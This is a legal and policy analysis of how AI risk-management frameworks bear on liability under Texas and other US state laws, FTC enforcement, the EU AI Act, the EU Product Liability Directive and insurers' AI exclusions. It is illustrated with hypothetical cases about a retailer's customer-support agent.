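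Law firms disagree about how much the change matters. Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks companies need defences less now that their obligations are clearer, and contrasts the new rules with "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks". Goodwin expects companies to keep using the frameworks anyway, because of how the new Act divides liability for discrimination.

If a court awards $100,000 to a borrower whom a lender's AI system discriminated against, and finds the lender 70 per cent at fault and the system's developer 30 per cent, the lender's share is $70,000 and the developer's is $30,000. The new Act voids any contract in which one of them agrees to cover the other's share, although either may insure against its own. Each therefore has a reason to keep test records that reduce its share. Goodwin's prediction is plausible for companies that face discrimination claims, while Shook,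 Hardy & Bacon are right that a company can now comply with the Act without consulting any of the five frameworks.

### What the Texas Act requires

Texas law still names a NIST document, but the protection is narrower than many summaries suggest. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) prohibits a short list of mostly intentional acts, such as developing an AI system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. The codified version, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and must first give the company 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for each the court considers uncurable.

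Under section 552.105(e), a defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from somebody who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines from a state agency
- an internal review process, provided that the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI

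The NIST framework therefore matters only to a company that relies on an internal review to discover the problem. A company that discovers it by testing doesn't need a framework, and complying with NIST isn't enough for a company that never discovers the problem. The wording of the statute doesn't support the account in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025), which presents substantial compliance with NIST as an alternative to discovery, or that of Fryc, who describes a defence for companies that comply with it.

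Unlike Colorado's 2024 Act, section 552.105(e) does not require the defendant to have cured the violation. It fits awkwardly with the rest of TRAIGA, because a company can hardly "discover" its own intention to discriminate. But it might help an employer whose manager secretly configured a recruitment tool to reject older applicants, or a clinic that forgot to tell patients it was using AI, since that disclosure duty does not depend on intent.

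TRAIGA also contains a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". The presumption doesn't depend on any framework, and its effect is unclear because none of the prohibitions refers to reasonable care. It may be left over from the bill that Texas legislators first considered, which would have regulated high-risk systems much more extensively.

#### "Most recent version" and "another" framework

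In TRAIGA, the Texas Legislature named NIST's Generative AI Profile rather than the main NIST framework on its own. The act does not define substantial compliance with the Profile, which lists about 200 suggested actions. A company that had taken 150 of them could claim substantial compliance, and the attorney general could reply that the missing 50 included every test for bias.

The defendant has to follow the "most recent version" of the Profile. NIST is revising its main framework on the White House's instructions, but this will not affect the Texas defence unless NIST also rewrites the Profile. In that case, the defence will change without a vote by Texas legislators. For example, if a new edition left out harmful bias, a company could drop its bias testing and still comply.

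Timing could also cause trouble, because TRAIGA does not specify whether "most recent" means most recent at the time of the violation, the discovery or the lawsuit. It also gives companies no time to adapt to a new edition. Suppose NIST publishes one on 1 March and a company's internal review, which follows the old edition, uncovers a violation on 10 March. A court would probably be lenient about nine days, but a company still using the old edition a year later would have a much weaker argument.

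The company could avoid the problem by relying on "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework. ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious candidate. OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS are also well known, but the attorney general could argue that a list of risks and a catalogue of attacks are not frameworks for *managing* risk. Colorado's 2024 Act accepted an alternative only if it was at least as strict as the Act, and let the attorney general designate others. The Texas law has neither provision, so a court would have to decide which frameworks qualify.

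The records a company keeps while following a framework may be more useful earlier, during an investigation. After a single complaint through the official website, the attorney general can demand information about an AI system's purpose, training data, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring. A company that follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 should already have most of this information.

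### Other states

Montana imposed a narrow duty. According to Fryc, its SB 212 requires deployers of AI in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to have a risk management framework that considers external standards. A deployer could probably consider a standard, reject part of it for good reasons and still comply.

California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish whether and how far they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act requires them to disclose how they handle such standards. As Fryc describes these provisions, a developer could probably comply while using few external standards, as long as it disclosed this honestly. The disclosure could still matter in court, because a claimant can compare it with what the developer did.

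Illinois, Maryland and Vermont have considered going much further, with bills that would protect companies from product liability claims. To qualify, a deployer would need a risk management framework that incorporates external standards. A developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practices and send the state attorney general a data sheet on its intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and adversarial tests.

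Fryc groups these bills with TRAIGA, but TRAIGA provides a defence only against claims brought by the state, whereas these bills would provide one against claims brought by injured people. Suppose a heater's built-in chatbot tells a customer to bypass the safety switch, and the customer is burned. In most states today, a jury could weigh the developer's good testing records against the other evidence. Under these bills, the same records could end the product liability claim.

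| Law or bill | Role of the frameworks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Duty for deployers, part of a defence, and indirectly a presumption | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Texas TRAIGA | Condition for one form of the defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Montana SB 212 | Duty to consider external standards in critical infrastructure | Enacted |
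| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure by developers of the most advanced models | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 | Protection from product liability claims | Bills when Fryc surveyed them in 2026 |
| Washington HB 2157 | Presumption for companies that follow NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 | Bill when Fryc surveyed it in 2026 |

Fryc's survey predates Colorado's repeal, and state bills often fail or change within a single session. Before relying on any of these proposed protections, a company should check that the bill has passed and what the final text requires.

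Connecticut courts may treat an employer's anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in a discrimination case, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Testing does not free the employer from liability, but the rule gives employers a reason to test even if they never adopt a framework.

### Federal regulators

No federal statute requires private companies in general to follow the NIST framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against a company that falsely claims to follow it, because section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

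The FTC could challenge the furniture retailer's advertising if the retailer claimed that its support agent "complies with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" but had never tested the agent. An advertisement could also mislead by implying too much, for example if the retailer advertised an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covered only its warehouse software. The FTC has brought many similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in the EU–US Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data.

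The FTC generally cannot collect a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim under section 5 alone, but it can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. The retailer could avoid this risk by making no public claim about NIST, so this kind of enforcement encourages accurate claims more than adoption of NIST's framework.

In July 2026 the FTC also criticized Colorado's approach to discrimination in a proposed policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC accused Colorado's original Act of requiring companies to build ideological bias into their models. It argued that the new Act raises many of the same concerns and that section 5 of the FTC Act may override it. The FTC's theory is that developers who fear liability for discrimination will secretly alter accurate outputs, which would deceive consumers.

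The argument looks weak against the new Act, which removed the special duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law. A policy statement also cannot cancel a state law by itself, because a court would have to agree that the two conflict. Still, a developer that adjusts its model to reduce bias has good reason to record what it changed and why. Arnold & Porter recommends this, and NIST's framework would call for much the same documentation.

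On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the standards does not automatically break the law.

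The standards could still gain some legal force indirectly. If a company publicly promised to meet them and did not, it could face a deception claim, and a plaintiff in a negligence case could offer them as evidence of what leading developers considered reasonable. That evidence would be less persuasive against a furniture retailer, which doesn't develop models and never signed the accord.

### Should a statute name a framework?

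The best argument for naming a framework in law is certainty. "Reasonable care" gives a small company little idea of what to do, whereas a named framework gives it a list of tasks. Legislators can also borrow the work of specialists instead of writing technical rules they don't understand. A legal defence for following the framework also gives companies a reason to adopt good practices before anyone gets hurt.

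That incentive may be small. Suppose a Texas company estimates a 5 per cent chance each year that the attorney general will seek the maximum $200,000 for each of four uncurable violations. Its expected penalty is 5 per cent of $800,000, or $40,000. Leaving aside legal costs and bad publicity, even a perfect defence would save no more than that on average, so a $100,000 programme to follow the NIST Profile would not pay for itself through the defence alone. Tests costing $20,000 might, because TRAIGA also protects a company that discovers a violation through testing, even if it does not follow NIST.

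A law that names a framework can also reward paperwork, because a company can write extensive policies under the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 without making its product any safer. The defence in Colorado's 2024 law at least required the company to find and fix the violation. The product liability bills, as Fryc describes them, require deployers to do little more than follow the framework.

If a statute accepts any recognised framework, companies will tend to choose the cheapest to satisfy. If it accepts only one, they may neglect risks that the framework leaves out. A statute that cites a fixed edition of a framework goes out of date, but one that adopts updates automatically lets a federal agency or a private standards body change state law.

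Statutes can still refer to the frameworks. Colorado's discarded duty was a sensible compromise because it treated them as one factor in judging whether a programme was reasonable. It is much harder to justify letting compliance with a framework block injured people's claims entirely, because the five frameworks disagree so much about which harms to look for.

### What the rules do in cases A, B and C

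Suppose that the furniture retailer also sells to customers in Colorado and Texas. Its agent would mostly fall outside both states' AI laws.

In case A, the agent invents a refund right and the customer loses €400. Colorado's new Act does not apply, because buying a sofa falls outside the seven areas it covers. TRAIGA does not prohibit unintentional mistakes, and its requirement to disclose AI use applies to government agencies and health care, not shops. The FTC could treat false refund promises as deceptive, but it would be more likely to act if thousands of customers had received them. The customer can't sue under the FTC Act, so the claim would still rest on negligence or contract.

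In Case B, the retailer's agent discloses another customer's records because of prompt injection. The retailer did not intend this, and TRAIGA also protects a defendant when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way. But the same bill amended Texas privacy law. A supplier that processes personal data for another business must help that business secure data that an AI system collects or processes, and notify people of a breach. This duty could apply to the supplier of the retailer's agent. The FTC may also treat poor data security as an unfair practice, an authority that a federal appeals court upheld in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). OWASP's advice on limiting an agent's access would help the FTC show that the breach was avoidable.

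If a stalker then used the address to injure the customer, the bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont might let the agent's developer defeat a product liability claim by showing that it had followed industry best practices, even though the agent could read every customer's file.

In case C, the agent makes smaller payments to customers with certain names. TRAIGA bans developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Nobody told the agent to consider names, so the retailer probably did not violate the Act. The attorney general would have a better case if emails showed that managers had noticed the pattern and kept it because it saved money. But an investigation would normally begin with a complaint, and no customer can see the pattern from a single payment.

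Colorado's 2024 Act covered unintended discrimination, but it would not have helped either, because it didn't regulate decisions about goodwill payments like the one for the late sofa. The new Act doesn't cover them either. But if the retailer let the agent decide who could buy furniture in instalments, that would be a lending decision. A customer the agent refused could then ask for an explanation and a human review, and could sue the retailer and the agent's developer under Colorado's existing discrimination law.

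## How EU law treats voluntary standards

Texas lets a company choose any recognised framework for managing AI risk, but the EU AI Act reserves its main legal advantage for standards that the European Commission has requested and approved. If a company follows one of these standards, the authorities presume that it has met the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. None of the four voluntary frameworks has this status.

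The presumption concerns a company's duties to regulators. Injured people who want compensation have to rely on other laws, especially the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### From a request to a presumption

The process begins when the Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It did so for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects in the request, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

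A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, then drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in an "enquiry", and normally vote again on the final version. To save time, the two bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the second vote when the enquiry vote is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry will wait for the next edition, so a mistake already noticed could remain in the first.

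After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. The presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). An annex to each standard serves as a crosswalk with legal consequences, matching the standard's clauses to articles of the Act.

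Suppose an inspector doubts whether the lender's credit-scoring system keeps adequate logs. If the system follows a harmonised standard on logging, the inspector has to show that the logs do not meet the Act's requirements. Otherwise, the lender has to prove that they do. The lender may choose either route, because harmonised standards are voluntary.

The arrangement gives private organisations considerable influence over what the law means in practice. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, and the European Commission defended its procedures in a written reply. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Such complaints have some support in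 *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the ones at issue.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026, but it is not a harmonised standard. According to the Commission's FAQ, the standard's goals and definitions "are not aligned with the quality management system" that the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard on quality management systems.

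ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act differ partly in whose risks they count. The standard lets the lender weigh the €400,000 it saves on bad debts against the harm to wrongly refused applicants. Article 9 of the Act concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the lender's savings do not reduce a risk to applicants.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's processes, as Dhiman notes, while the Act requires evidence for each high-risk system separately. The draft European standards follow the Act. They have to help a provider show that a particular product meets requirements that protect people outside the company.

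These standards could still create new differences in terminology. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that the standards' definitions may not be fully consistent with the Act's. In a dispute, the Act's definitions would prevail.

### Which standards are finished

JTC 21 has published 18 documents and is working on 35 more, according to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Most of the published documents have no legal effect under the Act. These include technical reports on data quality and sustainable AI, and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

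Only one standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything", because a provider can organise its work well and still build a system that discriminates.

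The wording of Article 40 even leaves doubt about whether EN 18286 can provide a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which contains the quality management duty. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) gives a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's revised standardisation request likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. However, a 2026 amendment refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections, so the legislators evidently thought that standards could provide one for Article 17 as well. Authorities will probably accept that reading, but a careful provider would keep separate evidence that it complies with Article 17.

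Three of the most important drafts went out for enquiry in May 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 |

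The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is closest in subject to the NIST framework. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft would give developers objective criteria for judging whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability. The cybersecurity draft could therefore settle much of what Article 15(5) requires against prompt injection.

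iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives the planned date for the logging standard. The Commission took 94 days to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If it took as long to cite the logging standard, the presumption would be available from about 1 September 2027, three months before many providers need it. Three months is very little time to redesign a product, although providers can read the drafts earlier.

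If the standards are not produced, the European Commission can, under certain conditions, write "common specifications". *Article 41* gives these the same presumption of conformity as the standards.

### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the standards, in April and August 2025. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had reported in 2024 that committees were struggling to agree on what the standards should cover. By late 2025, companies still had no official explanation of how to meet duties that were due to start in August 2026.

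The EU responded with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, a delay of 16 months
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, a delay of 12 months

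The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems. Parliament had adopted its position on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the Council approved the text on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

The European Union attributes the delay partly to the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Fixed dates give companies more certainty than the Commission's proposal would have, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

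A provider that has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without complying with the duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also rewards a provider that releases an unfinished system in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

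### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind the furniture retailer's support agent, have no harmonised standard to follow. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The Commission refers developers to a code of practice, which it has endorsed.

A developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not create a presumption of compliance. A regulator with doubts about a signatory can ask the company to justify itself, whereas under a harmonised standard the regulator would bear the initial burden of proof. In practice the difference may be small, because the Commission would find it awkward to penalise a company for following a code it has assessed as adequate.

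The code also covers how developers of the most advanced models organise their work. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from the Commission's digital department, analyses Commitment 8. Under this commitment, developers must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

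The code adds another taxonomy. It requires every such developer to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model developer could handle all four well without stopping the retailer's agent from inventing refund policies.

### Products and damage under the revised directive

Complying with a standard does not protect a company from every private claim. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about defective stone in an Irish building, the Court of Justice held that a presumption based on a harmonised standard did not bind a national court deciding whether goods were fit for sale. The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, so they have to rely on national law, including the laws that implement the Product Liability Directive.

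The revised directive replaces one from 1985 and keeps its basic principle of strict liability. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, while American courts are still debating the question. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

Information is not a product, however, which could complicate liability claims over chatbots' answers. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's developer might argue that its wrong answers are also mere information. The better view is probably that the software's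 purpose is to produce answers, so dangerous answers can reveal a defect in it. The Court has not yet decided this under the new directive.

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover property or data used only for work, or damage to the defective product itself. Suppose the heater's chatbot tells a customer to bypass the safety switch. The heater catches fire and burns the customer, who loses €8,000 in medical bills and earnings. The fire also ruins a €300 carpet and the €150 heater. The customer can claim €8,300 from the manufacturer, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it. Under the 1985 directive, the customer could not have claimed for the carpet, because property damage had to exceed €500.

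Under the directive's recitals, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. Much of what the NIST framework calls harm is therefore outside the directive.

### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider all the circumstances. Those most relevant to AI include:

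- how the manufacturer presented the product, and how people could foreseeably use or misuse it
- whether it can go on learning after its release
- its interaction with other products, such as the tools an agent can use
- safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety
- any recall or other safety intervention

Because claimants normally cannot see inside an AI system, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. This is a much larger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, since many European legal systems have nothing like American discovery. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but five rebuttable presumptions help them.

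| What the court presumes | What has to be established first | How a voluntary framework could help |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | By indicating which records should exist |
| A defect | The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this type of damage | Hardly at all |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | It is rarely needed |
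| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | By linking types of flaw to types of harm |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant's account is likely | By supporting that likelihood |

#### Mandatory rules and voluntary lists

The second presumption explains most of the difference between law and guidance. When a legislature has made a requirement mandatory, it is fair to make a manufacturer that ignored it explain why its product was safe anyway, but nobody with that authority approved the OWASP list. A presumption based on voluntary frameworks would also be unworkable when they conflict, because almost every product departs from at least one.

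Breaking a mandatory rule leads to a presumption that the product was defective only if the rule is meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the heater burned a customer, the breach of a fire safety rule would lead to that presumption. The manufacturer would also break the AI Act's transparency rule if the heater's chatbot never told the customer that it was a machine, but that would not lead to the presumption, because the rule is not meant to prevent burns.

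A manufacturer that departs from a harmonised standard has not necessarily broken the law, since it may have met the underlying requirement in another way. The departure does not create a presumption of defect, although a claimant may use it as evidence that the requirement was not met. Complying with the standard does not create a presumption that the product was safe either. A company can rely on the AI Act's presumption of conformity against regulators, but the directive gives it no equivalent against injured people.

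The Omnibus unintentionally leaves a gap between the new liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, and the Act's high-risk requirements, which begin in December 2027 or August 2028. Providers cannot breach those requirements before they begin, so until then claimants will have to base the presumption on other mandatory rules, such as those on medical devices or general product safety.

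Voluntary frameworks remain useful as evidence. OWASP's advice on limiting an agent's permissions could help show what safety the public may expect, and a test based on the NIST framework could help the manufacturer. A judge may decide how much weight to give each.

#### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period includes any time after the sale when the product was still under the manufacturer's control, for example through updates. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice interpreted the older version of this defence to mean the most advanced knowledge, regardless of industry practice, provided that knowledge was accessible.

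OWASP and MITRE publish their lists free of charge, so the defence is difficult to use for any flaw they describe. A developer could not plausibly claim in 2027 that prompt injection was undiscoverable, because OWASP listed it in 2023. The defence could still succeed for a genuinely new attack. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive.

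A separate defence covers defects that result from obeying the law. A company that followed ISO/IEC 42001 cannot use this defence, because no law required it to follow the standard.

#### Transposition

A directive, unlike a regulation, generally takes effect through national legislation, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each country has notified, and claimants should check it before relying on the new rules.

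Late transposition would matter to a claimant because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it could not rewrite a statute that excluded software. The claimant might then have to sue the state for failing to transpose the directive, which is slow and uncertain.

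### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including some that product liability does not cover. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have made causation easier to prove. If an employer carelessly ignored the instructions for a recruitment tool, and the tool rejected a qualified applicant, the applicant would still have had to prove the employer's fault, but the court could then have presumed that the fault led to the tool's decision. The employer could have rebutted that presumption. The proposal would not have created new types of compensable loss, so the applicant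 would also have needed a claim under national law.

Supporters of the withdrawal argued that companies already had to adapt to the AI Act and the new product liability rules, and that a third set of rules would overlap with both. They also doubted that a directive would produce uniform law, since each country would have fitted it into its own fault rules. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Critics said the decision left claimants with 27 different national systems and mainly benefited large technology companies.

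As critics point out, the revised Product Liability Directive does not help someone who loses a job or a loan because of an AI system. The withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have filled only part of this gap, because its disclosure rule was limited to high-risk systems and claimants would still have had to prove fault.

### What EU law does in cases A, B and C

In case A, the invented refund right, the customer's €400 loss is purely financial, so product liability does not apply and the customer would rely mainly on contract law. EU consumers can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but not if the goods were made to their specifications, as this sofa was. The claim therefore depends on the agent's promise. A national court would have to decide whether the promise became part of the contract, and a screenshot of it would be better evidence than any risk framework.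 The customer could also argue that the false promise was a misleading commercial practice, for which EU law requires member states to provide remedies, including compensation.

In case B, the agent discloses another customer's name, address and order history. The directive covers the destruction and corruption of data but not leaks, so that customer would turn to Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows compensation for material and non-material damage. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as non-material damage, and that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. The retailer would find that difficult because OWASP had publicly warned against giving agents more access than they need. The customer may therefore have a better claim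 under the GDPR than under the common law of negligence.

If a stalker used the address to injure the customer, the directive could also apply, with the software supplier as the manufacturer. The customer would have to show that the agent was defective and that the leak led to the injury. The stalker's crime would not reduce the supplier's liability to the customer. The directive also has no best-practice defence like the one proposed in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont.

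The smaller payments in case C are discrimination, which the directive leaves to equality law. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 applies to goods and services offered to the public, and it covers unintentional practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. If the customers establish facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer has to prove that there was none. The difference between €14 and €20 across 2,000 nearly identical complaints would probably be enough to suggest it.

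The customers would have difficulty obtaining those figures. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to the employer's information about the successful candidate, although a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything. The AI Liability Directive's disclosure rule would not have helped these customers either, because the retailer's agent is probably not a high-risk system. A bias test under the NIST framework would have produced the evidence they need, but no EU rule on AI requires the retailer to run one.

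## How insurers define AI risk in their policies

A judgment is worth little to an injured person if the defendant can't pay it, so many claims depend on the defendant's insurance. Insurers have begun to mention AI in their policies, mostly to exclude it. These exclusions generally apply based on whether AI was involved in a loss, not on which of the risks listed by OWASP or NIST occurred.

### From a loss to a payment

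Before a policy's exclusions matter, a loss must fall within the *insuring agreement*, which contains the insurer's promise. The standard American general liability policy has three such promises. Coverage A covers bodily injury and property damage that result from an accident, which the policy calls an "occurrence". Coverage B covers "personal and advertising injury", a list of wrongs such as defamation and some invasions of privacy. Coverage C pays limited medical expenses after an accident, whoever was at fault. The loss must also meet the policy's *trigger*, the event that must happen while the policy is in force, such as an injury or a customer's claim.

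The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, but if the exclusion has an exception, the policyholder usually has to prove that the exception applies. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* explains that courts also require exclusions to be clear and read them narrowly. Where the wording has two reasonable meanings, courts generally choose the one that favours the policyholder, because the insurer wrote the policy. This rule is weaker for a large company that negotiated the wording itself.

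An insurer's duty to defend is wider than its duty to pay. Suppose a customer burned by a heater sues the manufacturer, blaming both its chatbot's advice and the heater's faulty wiring. Even if the manufacturer's policy excludes AI, the insurer would generally have to defend the whole lawsuit, because the wiring claim could be covered.

Some claims fall outside a policy's coverage before any exclusion is considered. In *Hartford v. Instagram*, a Delaware court ruled in February 2026 that a group of insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of lawsuits over platforms allegedly designed to addict children. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, call the decision troubling for policyholders. The case did not involve an AI exclusion, but insurers could use similar reasoning against a developer that deliberately designed a chatbot to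 keep lonely users talking. The argument would be much weaker against a retailer whose chatbot gave a wrong answer.

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so an AI loss was covered if the same loss without AI would have been. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when insurers found that they were paying under ordinary policies for hacking losses they had never priced. They responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies.

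### Three definitions of AI

The most influential exclusions come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard forms for American insurers. (The office is also known as ISO, but it has nothing to do with the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001.) Since January 2026 insurers have been able to attach three optional forms to their policies:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
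- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury part.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies on products and completed work.

All three define generative AI as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints the full text.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers' liability, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. It applies to any system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", including predictions, recommendations and decisions. *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (Gale, 2025) traces this wording to a definition that the OECD, a group of 38 countries, agreed in 2023 for use in laws. The EU AI Act's definition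 of an AI system comes from the same source. But the Act then sorts AI systems by purpose and imposes few duties for most of them, whereas Berkley's exclusion treats them all alike.

Hamilton Insurance Group limits its exclusion to generative AI that produces text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to users' prompts. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* lists the exclusion's examples, which include ChatGPT and Bard (renamed Gemini in 2024). The examples are not exhaustive, so the name change does not affect the cover.

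The table applies the three definitions to everyday software. A court could disagree with several of the answers.

| Software | Verisk | Berkley | Hamilton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot built on a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing assistant that redrafts emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spam filter trained on old emails | Arguable, if a spam label is a "response" | Yes | Probably not |
| Credit-scoring model trained on past loans | Arguable, if a score is a "response" | Yes | Probably not |
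| Chatbot that only recites fixed answers | No | Arguable | Probably not |
| Spreadsheet that adds up invoices | No | Probably not | No |

A chatbot that gives fixed answers is hard to classify under Berkley's wording. It may not "infer" anything, but the exclusion specifically lists promises made by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". That almost describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline never revealed what kind of chatbot it had. A policyholder could argue that the list only gives examples of AI use, so it doesn't include a chatbot without AI.

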